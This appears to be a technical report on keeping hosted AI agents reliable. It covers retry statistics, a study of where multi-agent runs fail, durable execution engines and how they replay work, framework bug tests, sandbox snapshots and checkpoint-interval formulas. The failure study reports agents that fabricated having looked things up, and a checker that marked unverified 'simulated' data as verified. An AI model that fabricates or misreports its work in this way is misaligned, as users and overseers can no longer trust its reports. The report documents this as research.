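How often retrying corrects an error depends on how errors are distributed. Of two models with a 1% error rate, one could have a 1% chance of error on each attempt at any input, while the other always fails on the same 1% of inputs. With a perfect check and three attempts, the first model's error rate falls to one in a million, while the second's stays at 1%. Real models fall somewhere between the two, but *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that a small subset of inputs caused most of their failures.

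*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 test from Google, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Under a stricter score, a model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). By that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

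With four attempts at each variant, a model must give sixteen correct answers to pass a family. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass only 61% of families. The actual figure is 86%, which suggests that the errors are concentrated in certain families. An agent's failure rate would then depend on how often its work includes these difficult inputs.

The 86% figure comes from an exam built from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it does not estimate how often agents fail at ordinary work. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more for an agent that reads scanned invoices than for one that receives prices as text. The exam also leaves out tools and long tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that success on a single attempt and consistent success diverge as tasks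 get longer, so results on short tasks can overstate the reliability of a long-running agent.

### Where errors enter long runs

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find out where long runs go wrong. The runs came from two public collections and mostly involved answering research questions. The researchers used Claude, an AI model, to read the full record of each run and identify the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure. They also used it to identify whether anything in the record contradicted the fault, and which controls could have detected and corrected it.

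Errors usually occurred early in a run. In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the 95 runs, the median fault appeared 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, the failure began with a wrong decision despite adequate information in 42%, a fabrication, such as a claim to have looked something up, in 26%, and a misread or ignored observation in 11%. Faulty tool interfaces and outside systems accounted for about 8%.

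In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but did not correct the underlying mistaken assumption.

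The study then compares possible controls:

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A task definition and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stopping a stalled run | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |

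Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Restoring also requires a way to detect the error and identify when it began, which a saved copy doesn't provide.

One kind of failure is attributable to the hosting. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the harness then issued a "final answer" that no agent had produced. Resending the same text might only have triggered the filter again, but better software could at least have reported a failure. This finding comes from a simple text search, so it doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

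The other results depend on the AI's records, and no human checked a sample of them. However, among runs that already had a human label for where the error began, the AI's choice was within one step of that label in 59%. The collections date from 2025, so they involve older models. In 92 of the 95 runs, no agent changed a shared or outside system. The percentages for controls are judgements about what might have worked, and nobody reran the agents with those controls. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents fail.

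### How much of the failure rate better hosting can remove

A run succeeds if the infrastructure holds up and the agent's decisions are good enough. If H is the probability that the infrastructure holds up, and D is the probability that the decisions are good enough when it does, the overall success rate is H × D. Better hosting can raise H almost to 1, but raising the success rate above the current D requires better decisions.

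ShellBench, a recent benchmark, gives a rough value for D. It tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as reconciling expenses and replying to long email threads, in 53,100 graded runs. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model finished 62.5% of the tasks. The surrounding software may have caused some of the failures, so the true D could be somewhat higher.

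If hosting is poor and each of 40 steps has a 99% chance of completing, a run has a 67% chance of finishing. If 62.5% of finished runs succeed, overall success is 42% (0.67 × 0.625). Near-perfect hosting would raise it to about 62.5% and remove about a third of all failures. If the hosting already carried 99% of runs to the end, overall success would be 61.9%, and perfecting the hosting would add only 0.6 percentage points, removing less than 2% of failures.

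Cursor's early hosted agents, which often ran at one nine of reliability, were closer to the first case, so sturdier infrastructure was an obvious priority. For a service that already finishes 99% of its runs, the same money would probably do more good spent on a better model, clearer task limits and independent checks. Hosting matters more when the tasks are simple. If the model gets them right 99.9% of the time, a 1% hosting failure rate would account for about nine in ten failures.

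## Recording each step so that a run can resume

With durable execution, a run that crashes loses only the step in progress. As Prakash explains in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, the runtime saves the result of every step that interacts with the outside world, and replay uses those results to rebuild the program's state. Companies had used such systems to run payments and order handling for years before AI agents, as the vendor Restate points out in *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution*.

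### Workflow code and recorded steps

A durable program consists of workflow code, which determines what happens next, and steps, which do the work that can fail or give a different result each time, such as calling a model or sending an email. In a hosted agent, the agent loop is workflow code, and each model call or tool call is a step. Temporal calls its steps "activities" and the process that runs the code a "worker".

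Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* follows a program that handles a pizza order. It adds up the prices, looks up the distance to the customer, turns down deliveries of more than 25 km, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill. Only four lines involve the Temporal service: the distance lookup, the wait, the bill and the final return. At each of these, the worker sends the service a command, such as one to start a timer, and the service writes matching events to an event history in its database. A successful step produces three events, which mark when the service scheduled it, when a worker started it and when it finished. The service doesn't record the remaining lines because they are calculations that a worker can safely repeat.

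The event history is a stricter kind of session log. An engineer or a model can understand a loosely organised log, but replay works only if the software can match each entry to a particular command in the code.

### A crash during the approval wait

Suppose Stock Replenisher, the parts-ordering agent, has asked the procurement manager to approve a price, and its worker crashes the next day. The table shows a simplified history of the order. Temporal would write several events for most entries.

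| Entry | Event | Stored result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run starts | Part number and quantity needed |
| 2 | Model call finishes | Ask three suppliers for quotes |
| 3 | Email step finishes | Three requests sent |
| 4 | Quotes arrive | Three prices |
| 5 | Model call finishes | Choose supplier B at $4,200 and ask the manager |
| 6 | Email step finishes | Approval request sent |
| 7 | Timer starts | Send a reminder after three days |
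| | **The worker crashes** | |
| 8 | Manager's answer arrives | Approved at $4,200 |
| 9 | Timer stops | |
| 10 | Model call finishes | Place the order with supplier B |
| 11 | Order step finishes | Supplier's order number |

The crash destroys everything in the worker's memory, including the conversation with the model, but the first seven entries are safe in the database. The run doesn't need a worker while it waits for the manager, so nothing else happens until the manager answers. The service then adds entry 8 and gives the run to another worker, which has never handled this order.

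The new worker fetches the history and starts the workflow code from its first line, using the input from entry 1. When the code reaches the first model call, the software finds the answer in entry 2 and returns it without contacting the model. It handles the emails the same way, so the suppliers don't get a second request. Within moments the code has its old variables back and reaches the wait, where it finds the manager's answer. The history has no entry for the next model call, so the worker sends that call to the model and the run continues.

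If the worker had instead crashed while processing the manager's answer, Temporal would have waited ten seconds by default, then recorded a timeout and scheduled the work again.

### Why the code must behave the same way every time

Replay works only if the code issues the same commands in the same order when it runs again. Temporal's walkthrough includes a reporting program that breaks this rule. It draws a random number up to 100 and sleeps for four hours if the number is 50 or more. On the first run it draws 84, so the history contains a timer. On replay it draws 14, skips the sleep and goes straight to the report. The replay stops because this command doesn't match the next event in the history.

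By default, Temporal treats the mismatch as a temporary fault and keeps retrying, so the run stays stuck until someone repairs the code. An unattended agent stuck this way can look much like one that is waiting normally.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so following this rule requires making the model call a step. Temporal advises developers to put model calls, database queries and other outside requests in activities, whose results it records. On replay, the code receives the recorded answer and takes the same branch. Temporal also supplies replay-safe functions for the time and for random numbers, because even code that checks whether it is before noon could take a different branch on replay.

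The protection starts only when the call finishes. If a worker crashes while the model is still writing, the next worker has to call it again and may get a different answer. This wastes tokens, but the agent hasn't yet acted on the lost text. A user may have seen part of it, though. Ma says Cursor's apps detect such a retry, rewind the text on screen and show the new version.

Tools that run in parallel need extra care because they may start or finish in a different order on replay. Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman (2025) warned in *Durable AI Loops* that Restate therefore did not automatically support parallel tool calls. Developers had to group the calls inside a single tool and run them with Restate's own functions for parallel execution.

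### Timers, waits for people and retries

A durable timer lets the worker shut down while a run waits. The service stores the timer in a database and resumes the run when the time comes, whereas an ordinary program that sleeps for three days must stay in memory throughout. Ewen and colleagues point out that this saves money on platforms that charge by the millisecond, because the customer pays only while the agent is working.

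Waiting for a person works similarly, except that a message ends the wait. DBOS's *Durable Execution for Building Crashproof AI Agents* gives the example of a refund agent for an online shop. If a purchase cost more than $1,000, the program emails a manager and waits. Clicking the approve or reject button in the email sends a web request with the run's identifier, so the answer reaches the right refund even if the server has restarted several times.

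The sample program also rejects the refund if the manager hasn't approved it by a deadline. This is safe for refunds, because an unanswered email can't cause a payment. The same rule would be risky for the stock-ordering agent, because the factory could run out of parts while the manager was on holiday. A reminder and a second approver would be better for that agent.

Most durable execution products can also retry a failed step automatically, with increasing delays between attempts. Suppose the first retry comes after one second and the delay then doubles each time, up to five minutes. If the model provider goes down for two hours, the agent makes 32 failed attempts and succeeds about three and a half minutes after service returns. Retrying every second would take about 7,200 attempts, and thousands of agents doing so at once could slow the provider's recovery.

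No retry rule can remove the gap between the supplier accepting the order and the worker reporting back. If the worker crashes in that gap, the history shows a step that started but never finished, exactly as it would if the order had never gone out, so the service runs the step again. Engineers call this "at least once" execution. Repeating a model call does little harm, but repeating the order could buy the parts twice unless the supplier can recognise the repeat, for instance by an idempotency key (a label that stays the same on every attempt).

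### Where different products keep the record

Temporal runs as a separate service with its own database, and the developer's workers connect to it. It can host agents built with toolkits from several other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Temporal's *Durable AI*.

Restate also runs a server, but places it in front of the agent, so every request to the agent passes through it. The server keeps a journal of completed steps. DBOS is a library that developers add to the application, and it stores its record in a Postgres database, which leaves fewer systems to operate. Like Temporal, both products recover by running the code again with the saved results. They differ from Temporal mainly in where the record is stored and who maintains it.

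Microsoft offers a managed version called Durable Task on its Azure cloud. Microsoft stores the record, including model replies and tool results, and resumes a failed run on a healthy machine. Its separate Agent Framework has workflows that save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state. The developer controls when to save them, and Microsoft lists recovery as manual.

Many agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) provide checkpoints. LangGraph, for example, saves the state of a run as the run moves through a graph of tasks. To resume, the framework loads a saved state instead of rebuilding it from the beginning.

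| Approach | Where the record is | How a run recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A separate service and its database | Automatic replay of the event history |
| Restate | A server in front of the agent | Automatic replay of the journal |
| DBOS | The application's Postgres database | Automatic replay when the application restarts |
| Azure Durable Task | A service that Microsoft manages | Automatic, on another machine |
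| Framework checkpoints | Storage the developer chooses | Loads a saved state, often after the developer's code asks for it |

Saving an agent's files does not replace recording its completed steps. Vercel's *Making every harness durable* explains that a virtual machine with a permanent disk doesn't automatically record which model and tool calls have finished. In October 2026, Vercel released a tool that adds this record to existing coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. In Vercel's example, an agent has opened a code change and is waiting for automated tests when its process hits a time limit. A new process reads the completed results from the log and continues waiting for the tests.

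Restate argues that framework checkpoints give weaker guarantees than a dedicated engine, and is particularly concerned that two copies of an agent could write to the same run at once. Restate sells a dedicated engine, so this claim needs independent testing.

### What *Resume Means Resume* proved and measured

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, provides one. Khan, an independent researcher, sets out six properties that a system should have if it lets runs stop and continue:

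- A resumed run continues from the last recorded state.
- No external action happens twice within one line of execution.
- If a developer deliberately branches a run to try a different answer, each branch follows its own answer.
- The system refuses to save invalid state.
- A paused run uses each approval only once.
- Two recoveries from identical records make the same choices about what to skip.

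A system that refused ever to resume would satisfy all six, so Khan adds that runs must eventually finish.

Khan wrote a mathematical model of a reference design and gave computer-checked proofs that the design has all six properties, however many tasks a run contains. A separate program also checked every reachable state of a ten-task version, about 7.4 million states. These results show that a single design can have all six properties, but not that any product does.

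Another proof shows that a message sent to a paused run needs a label that separates a retry from a new branch. Suppose the same "approve" message reaches the run twice. The second copy might be a network duplicate, which the system should ignore, or a developer's request to run the approved branch again, which it should carry out. If nothing in the message distinguishes the two cases, the system has to respond to both in the same way and will be wrong in one of them, and choosing at random doesn't help.

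Khan then tested specific releases from July 2026. Most tests replaced the model with a simple program, so chance could not affect the results, and counted external actions in a record kept outside the framework.

| Product | After a crash or restore | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| DBOS 2.27.0 | Did not repeat the recorded step | Passed every test |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, approval as two steps | Did not repeat completed work | Passed every test |
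| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, wait inside a step | Repeated the work before the wait, as its documentation warns | Passed |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Did not repeat completed work | Rejected corrupted state |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated completed work after a crash | Ignored a changed answer, saved invalid state and let several processes use one approval |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated completed work | Not tested |
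| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Could not resume after a crash inside a step | Rejected corrupted state |

In the LangGraph test, the task ran again even though the framework had already saved its result and the documentation says that successful tasks won't rerun. CrewAI's failure was harder to spot. A completed method ran a second time, but because CrewAI had rebuilt its state from the starting values, the final state looked correct. If the method had charged a card, the final state would not have shown the second charge.

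The concurrency test supports Restate's concern about two writers. Khan had up to 16 processes deliver the same approval to one paused LangGraph run. When all 16 started together, the approved action happened 16 times in each of ten trials, on both databases tested. LangGraph did not mark the approval as used until the approved step had finished, so the processes didn't have to arrive at the same instant. When that step took two seconds, four processes arriving up to a second apart all carried out the action. If the stock-ordering agent had this flaw and the manager double-clicked "approve", two workers could each place an order.

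In all three frameworks that Khan tested with a crash during the wait itself, the approval request survived and the action happened once after the answer. Several frameworks can therefore already handle the crash in the stock-ordering example. A crash during the short bursts of work before and after the wait is more dangerous.

DBOS passed every test, but it faced a narrower set than LangGraph did. The crash test killed the process after DBOS had saved the step's result, so it didn't cover a crash between an external action and the record of it. Khan notes that outside systems still need a key to recognise repeated requests. Khan did not measure Temporal or Restate, so the paper gives no basis for ranking them against DBOS.

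Khan is the study's only author and also built a tool to repair the faults the study found. The results apply to particular versions, and two earlier LangGraph faults no longer occurred when Khan ran the tests. Khan does not estimate how often these faults occur in practice. However, the LangGraph fault with changed answers appeared in all five releases Khan tried and in all 80 runs with real Claude models, so it is not limited to one release or to the artificial tests.

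### Cursor's migration

While trying to make its early hosted agents more reliable, Cursor realised it was close to rebuilding much of what Temporal already provided, such as retries, scheduling across machines and recovery from the loss of a machine. It moved the agent loop to Temporal. Ma says this change alone raised the service's reliability from one nine, which was common in the early beta, to more than two. The loop no longer depends on the virtual machine where the agent edits code, so Cursor can pause or replace that machine without ending the run.

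Ma doesn't say whether the figures count time, requests or whole runs. The baseline is also an early design that Cursor calls fragile, so the comparison is good evidence for durable execution in general but not for choosing Temporal over its competitors.

Temporal now handles more than 50 million actions a day for Cursor, across more than 7 million workflows. If both figures cover the same day, each workflow averages only about seven actions. This low average fits Cursor's switch from giving each agent an "eternal" workflow that never ended to using shorter ones that exit after a single task. Ma says Cursor switched because short workflows make version upgrades easier.

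### Old histories under new code

Upgrades are difficult because replay runs the current code against a history that an earlier version produced. *Workflow Non-deterministic errors*, from Cadence, the project that Temporal grew out of, describes a simple case in which a developer deletes a one-hour wait from the code and restarts the worker while a run is in the middle of that wait. The replay fails because the history contains a timer that the new code never starts.

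The stock-ordering agent could easily hit the same problem. Suppose a developer adds a credit check on the supplier just before the approval email. This works for new orders. But for an order already awaiting approval, the next event in the history is the email, while the next step in the new code is the credit check. When the manager approves the price, the run gets stuck without ordering the parts.

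The risk grows with the length of the run. If the company releases new code every week, at least three releases will happen during a 23-day order, while a ten-minute task will rarely overlap with one.

A developer can usually change a prompt while runs are in progress, because Temporal matches a step by its type and identifier, not by the data the code passes to it. Completed model calls keep their old answers, and later calls use the new prompt. But adding, removing or reordering steps and timers breaks a replay.

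Temporal recommends keeping some workers on the old code so that each run can finish on the version it started on. For the stock-ordering agent, the company would have to keep the old workers, and any bugs in their code, running for more than three weeks. The alternative, called patching, puts both versions in the same program and has each run follow the right one. This avoids extra workers, but old branches accumulate in the code until someone removes them.

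Developers can also test for the problem before a release. Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes* describes a replay test, which runs the new code against saved histories from earlier runs and reports any mismatch. The test can only find mismatches in situations those histories contain, so a company should include runs that were waiting, retrying and handling errors.

Cursor's short workflows avoid much of the problem, because each new task starts on the latest code with an empty history. The stock order could work this way too. One workflow would get the quotes, send the approval request and end. The manager's answer would start a second workflow to place the order, and each later delivery check would be a separate workflow. No workflow would be open during the long waits, so releasing new code then could not break a replay. Each workflow would still have to pass the chosen supplier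 and price to the next, and new code would have to read data saved by old code. That is usually easier than keeping every past sequence of steps valid.

### What durable execution costs

Recording each step takes time. In Khan's tests, DBOS took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long to respond to an approval as a framework's ordinary checkpoints did. The delay hardly matters after a two-day wait, or compared with a model call, which often takes several seconds. It matters more for an agent that makes many quick tool calls while a customer waits.

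The record also takes up space. Temporal's *Workflow Execution limits* lists a maximum of 51,200 events or 50 MB per history, with warnings from 10,240 events or 10 MB. At three events per step, the event limit allows at most about 17,000 steps. Agents may reach the size limit much sooner, because the history includes the data passed to each step. If every model call carries 100 KB of conversation, roughly 17,000 English words, the history reaches 50 MB after 500 calls. Developers can avoid this by storing the conversation elsewhere and passing only a reference to it.

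A run that nears a cap can also close and continue as a new run with an empty history, carrying over only its essential state. Temporal calls this Continue-As-New. Mistral AI, a French AI company, has the same two caps and the same mechanism in its workflow service. Temporal doesn't limit how long a run can last, so a run that mostly waits could stay open for years.

A long history also slows recovery, because a new worker has to load it and replay the code from the start. In *Durable execution without history replay*, Abdelrahman (2026) proposes saving the program's exact position and live state at each recorded step, so that a new worker can load the latest copy and continue from there. Abdelrahman is developing this method as a product, Trigora. The method should make recovery time depend less on the length of the run, but it doesn't obviously solve the upgrade problem, because a saved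 position belongs to a particular version of the code.

The last drawback is that developers must keep clocks, random numbers and outside requests out of the workflow code, and must consider every unfinished run before they rearrange it. A programmer who doesn't know these rules can write code that works until a run crashes and has to resume.

### A durable run can still be wrong

Prakash's *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* has a section titled "Durable is not the same as correct". The problems it lists include outcomes the agent never sees and changes in the world while the agent waits.

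Replay restores the information the agent had, which may be out of date. In the stock-ordering example, the recorded quote is $4,200. If supplier B raised its price while the manager was deciding, a recovered agent would still have the old figure, and so would an agent that had never crashed. The agent should still replay the quote step, because the code needs the original answer to get back to where it was. But it also needs a new step that checks the current price before it places the order, and a rule for what to do if that price is higher than the manager approved.

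Durable execution also preserves bad decisions. If the model misreads a quote and chooses a supplier that sells the wrong part, the history records that choice as a successful step, and every replay returns it. The record does make the mistake easier to trace, because an engineer can see which quote the model read and what it chose.

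## Saving, restoring and rewinding the agent's machine

A record of completed steps shows a new worker what the agent has done, but it doesn't contain the files the agent wrote or the programs it left running. Many of these exist only on the agent's sandbox machine, so a hosted service needs a separate way to keep or rebuild them.

### Anthropic's move out of one container

In Anthropic's original single-container design, the harness could edit files directly, and the engineers didn't have to design connections between separate services. But if the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic compares such a server to a pet that its owner can't risk losing, and its engineers wanted servers to be more like cattle, which are interchangeable.

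The redesign separates the harness, the session log and the sandbox, and links them through a few calls:

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `provision({resources})` | Builds a sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a command in the sandbox, or uses another tool, and returns text |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
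| `getSession(id)` | Fetches the session's log |

Suppose Stock Replenisher, the parts-ordering agent, needs to compare three quotes in a spreadsheet. The harness requests a sandbox, sends it commands and writes each event to the log. If the sandbox fails halfway through, the harness receives a tool-call error and passes it to the model. If the model retries, the harness gets a new sandbox. If the harness itself fails, the service starts another one, which fetches the log and continues the session from the last event.

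Sessions also start faster. In the old design, every session had to wait for its container to start, copy the code repository and fetch pending events, even if the agent never used the sandbox. Now the model can start work as soon as the harness has the log, and the harness creates a sandbox only when the agent needs one. The median time to first token, the wait between accepting a task and producing the first piece of a response, fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile fell by over 90%. The larger drop among the slowest sessions suggests that container start-up had caused most of the longest waits. The separation also keeps access tokens away from the code the agent writes.

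However, a recipe can restore only what it lists, such as a code repository. If the spreadsheet was half finished when the sandbox failed, the new sandbox won't contain it unless a copy was saved elsewhere.

### What a machine snapshot contains

A machine snapshot can preserve half-finished work. Cortex's *sandboxing agents part 2*, from a software company's engineering blog, lists the three parts of a snapshot of a microVM (a small, fast-starting virtual machine): the state of the processor and virtual devices, the contents of memory (the running programs and their data), and the disk (the files). Restoring all three lets each program continue from where it stopped.

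Cognition takes its snapshots from the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. Its agent, Devin, may finish a code change and then wait hours for automated tests or days for a reviewer. Cognition saves the machine, shuts it down and restores it when the test result or reviewer's comment arrives. The company doesn't pay for computing during the wait, and the agent keeps its running programs. Cognition says that making this reliable across thousands of simultaneous sessions took longer than any other infrastructure it has built.

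This method suits an agent whose working environment is slow to rebuild. The stock-ordering agent probably doesn't need it for its two-day wait, because it can continue from a few quotes and the session log.

Snapshots are fairly quick to save and restore. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a faster snapshot system, timed two existing sandbox products. E2B took 1.07 seconds to save a machine and 0.42 seconds to restore it, while CubeSandbox took 0.84 and 0.64 seconds. Restoring by copying the files, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds, of which copying the files took only 4%.

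Memory and files have to come from the same moment. If a database program saves a new record, and the service later restores the program's memory from after the save with a disk copy from before it, the program will look for a record that isn't there. *DeltaBox* criticises tools that save only memory because they leave someone else to coordinate the disk copy.

### When a machine dies between snapshots

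A snapshot can't preserve anything that happened after it was taken. In *Cloud Agent running for >1 hour just disappeared*, a Cursor customer, durden, describes a hosted agent that was running a large data import. After about an hour, the terminal sessions and files vanished, and the agent seemed unaware that anything had happened.

Cursor's support staff replied that the company had lost the virtual machine and built a new one from a snapshot of the customer's environment. The conversation came back automatically, so the agent kept going. But the import had stopped, and the customer had lost the terminal sessions and any files not yet committed to Git, which records versions of code.

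durden's agent lost its machine twice more on 6 July. In the morning, Cursor's systems cleaned up the machine while the agent was still using it. A few hours later, the replacement machine stopped responding, and Cursor replaced it after about 30 minutes of failed retries. The conversation and committed work survived both times, but the import and its output files did not. Support staff said the second failure that day had a different mechanism from the earlier incident. They advised committing work often, writing long jobs so they can resume, and not relying on background programs to keep running.

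One customer's experience doesn't establish a failure rate, but it shows the limit of durable execution. Cursor's agent loop survived the loss of the machine, as intended, but the agent's conversation still indicated that an import was running when it wasn't running on the new machine. A harness that replaces a machine should at least tell the model about the replacement and list the missing files and programs.

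### What a checkpoint must capture

Saving the whole machine after every turn would prevent most of these losses, but it would be slow when many agents share a server. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves only the changes that matter for recovery.

The difficulty is that a tool call doesn't reveal its effects. A command that runs a script might print a line, rewrite a hundred files or start a program that stays open for hours. The operating system can observe those changes but doesn't know when the agent has finished a turn. Crab combines the two kinds of information:

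1. A relay between the agent and the model watches for the agent's next request, which shows that the last turn's tools have finished.
2. A monitor in the operating system reports which files and programs have changed since the last checkpoint. It ignores programs that have already exited.
3. Crab saves nothing, the files, the running programs, or both.
4. It does this while the model is composing its reply. If the reply arrives first, Crab holds it until the checkpoint is complete.

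Between 70% and 87% of turns needed no checkpoint, depending on the agent, because many turns only read files or print information. Wu and colleagues checked the monitor against 2,063 turns labelled by hand. The monitor missed no change that mattered for recovery, though it sometimes saved files unnecessarily.

The main experiment replayed tasks the agents had already solved, with one crash at a random point in each. The table shows how often the recovered run still produced a correct result.

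| What the system restores | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Whatever Crab has saved | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A correct result on SWE-bench usually depends only on the changed files, because the task is to repair a software project. Many Terminal-Bench tasks, however, need a program such as a server to be running at the end.

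Replay may understate how well the lighter methods work in practice, because a live model can notice that something is missing and repair it. In a separate test with a live model on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, restoring only the conversation succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 6% under replay. Restoring the files as well raised the live model's success rate to only 34%, so recovery still failed in most cases.

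With 96 sandboxes on one server, a typical Claude Code task took 126 seconds without any crash or checkpoints. With one crash, it took 127 seconds using Crab and 201 seconds if the agent started again from scratch. When everything was saved after every turn, the task took 476 seconds, more than twice as long as starting again from scratch, because the sandboxes competed for the same disks.

These results also qualify Cognition's claim that containers offer no reliable way to save and restore their full state. Crab used existing tools to do this, and recovery worked in every test. But the tests used short tasks on a single type of server, so they don't show that the method would be reliable across Cognition's thousands of long sessions.

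If a sandbox crashes while running a command, Crab restores the sandbox and sends the command again without reporting the crash to the agent. This is harmless if the command only edits files in the sandbox, since the restored files don't include the interrupted edit, but it isn't safe if the command may already have changed an outside system.

### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints take time, while infrequent ones put more work at risk. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), gave a simple rule for balancing the two. If C is the time one checkpoint takes and M is the mean time between failures, the best interval between checkpoints is approximately

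T = √(2CM)

The formula minimizes the total time lost to saving and to failures. Saving once every T hours takes up a fraction C/T of the time. On average, a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 hours of work. With one failure every M hours, this loss takes up a fraction T/2M of the time. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that the total is lowest when the two fractions are equal. Solving C/T = T/2M for T gives Young's formula.

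If a checkpoint takes 30 seconds (C = 1/120 hour) and the machine fails once every 200 hours, T is √(2 × 200/120), or about 1.8 hours.

| Time between checkpoints | Time spent saving | Expected loss from failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5.0% | 0.04% | 5.04% |
| 1 hour | 0.83% | 0.25% | 1.08% |
| 1.83 hours | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.91% |
| 4 hours | 0.21% | 1.0% | 1.21% |
| 24 hours | 0.03% | 6.0% | 6.03% |

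The total overhead changes little near the best interval, so a rough estimate of M is good enough. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applied the formula to a language model training run on 504 graphics processors. The run failed every 56 hours on average. In one phase, the operators saved every 81.5 minutes, about 1.4 times the recommended interval, and the total overhead was 1.82%, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

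### How well the formula fits agents

Young's formula assumes that the time between failures is much longer than the time a checkpoint takes, and that both stay constant, according to *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017). Agents usually meet the first condition. If E2B's 1.07 seconds replaces the 30 seconds in the example, the best interval falls to about 21 minutes, which is still over a thousand times longer than the checkpoint. But the time a checkpoint takes can change sharply during a run as memory use changes. Wu and colleagues cite measurements in which an agent's software used about 185 MB of memory normally and more than 4 GB in bursts.

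*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) points out that C should include only the time that delays the work. Crab does nearly all its saving while the agent waits for the model, so its effective C is often close to zero. Under the formula, Crab should then save almost constantly, but in practice the capacity of the server's disks limits how often it can.

The formula also treats work as building up at a steady rate, but the stock-ordering agent works in short bursts and then waits for days. A checkpoint at the start of each wait protects everything it has done, and another an hour later would save the same state. It therefore makes more sense to schedule checkpoints by turns than by hours. Inspect, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute for testing models, lets users do this. One of the institute's examples saves a checkpoint every three turns and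 restores the latest one when the user retries a crashed test.

For short tasks, it may be best not to save at all. If a machine fails once every 200 hours, only about one in 6,000 two-minute tasks will hit a failure, and rerunning that task takes about two minutes. Crab's experiment put a crash in every task, so Crab would save much less time on a machine that rarely fails. Checkpoints are more valuable when runs are long or failures are frequent, as they can be on the discounted "spot" machines that cloud companies can take back at short notice. Crab could save and restore a sandbox in about 0.7 seconds in total, and five such interruptions per task added only about 3% to the median time.

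The least suitable assumption for agents is that a checkpoint saves as much time as the work it protects took. Akewar and Ranjan (2026) tested this assumption in *RippleCP* with a coding agent on 12 software repair tasks. They ran the agent to a chosen failure point, then compared recovery from a new checkpoint with recovery from whatever had existed before it, for a total of 53 comparisons.

| | Work protected | Recovery with it | Recovery without it | Net saving |
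|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's first checkpoint | 156.5 seconds | 100.8 seconds | 200.8 seconds | 100.0 seconds |
| An additional checkpoint one step later | 41.8 seconds | 100.6 seconds | 99.5 seconds | −1.1 seconds |

An ordinary program repeats lost work in much the same way and takes about as long. A model solves the problem again from wherever it restarts, and may do so differently. In these tasks, going back one step further took the agent no extra time, so the additional checkpoint saved none. Akewar and Ranjan also had the agent's own ratings of how important each step was, but high ratings did not identify the most valuable checkpoints. Among first checkpoints, those with higher ratings were, if anything, less valuable.

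The study is small, and its tasks had only three or four steps, with almost three quarters of the work in the first. A run with several stages that are hard to redo could well benefit from several checkpoints. In practice, it is better to save after such a stage, such as a long software installation, than at fixed intervals.

### Saving when the agent itself may be wrong

A crash is obvious at once, but an agent's wrong decision may go unnoticed and be saved in a checkpoint. The service therefore has to check the agent's work before relying on the saved copy, which adds overhead to each checkpoint.

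A simplified calculation shows the trade-off between checking often and repeating more steps after an error. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of containing an error, and a check takes as much work as one step and always detects an error. The agent does k steps, checks them, and repeats all k until a check finds no error. The average work per useful step is then (1 + 1/k)/0.99ᵏ times the work of a single step. Checking after every step adds 102% to the work, checking every ten steps adds 22%, and checking only at the end of a 40-step run adds 53%.

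In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived an exact rule of this kind and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They predicted the cheapest interval from one set of data and tested the prediction on another, and it was correct for every price of checking they tried. Part of the evaluation relied on a program that could check whether each segment was correct, which is not possible for many agents' tasks. The calculation above also assumes that each retry is independent, but models often repeat the same error on the same input.

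### Choosing a checkpoint that is still sound

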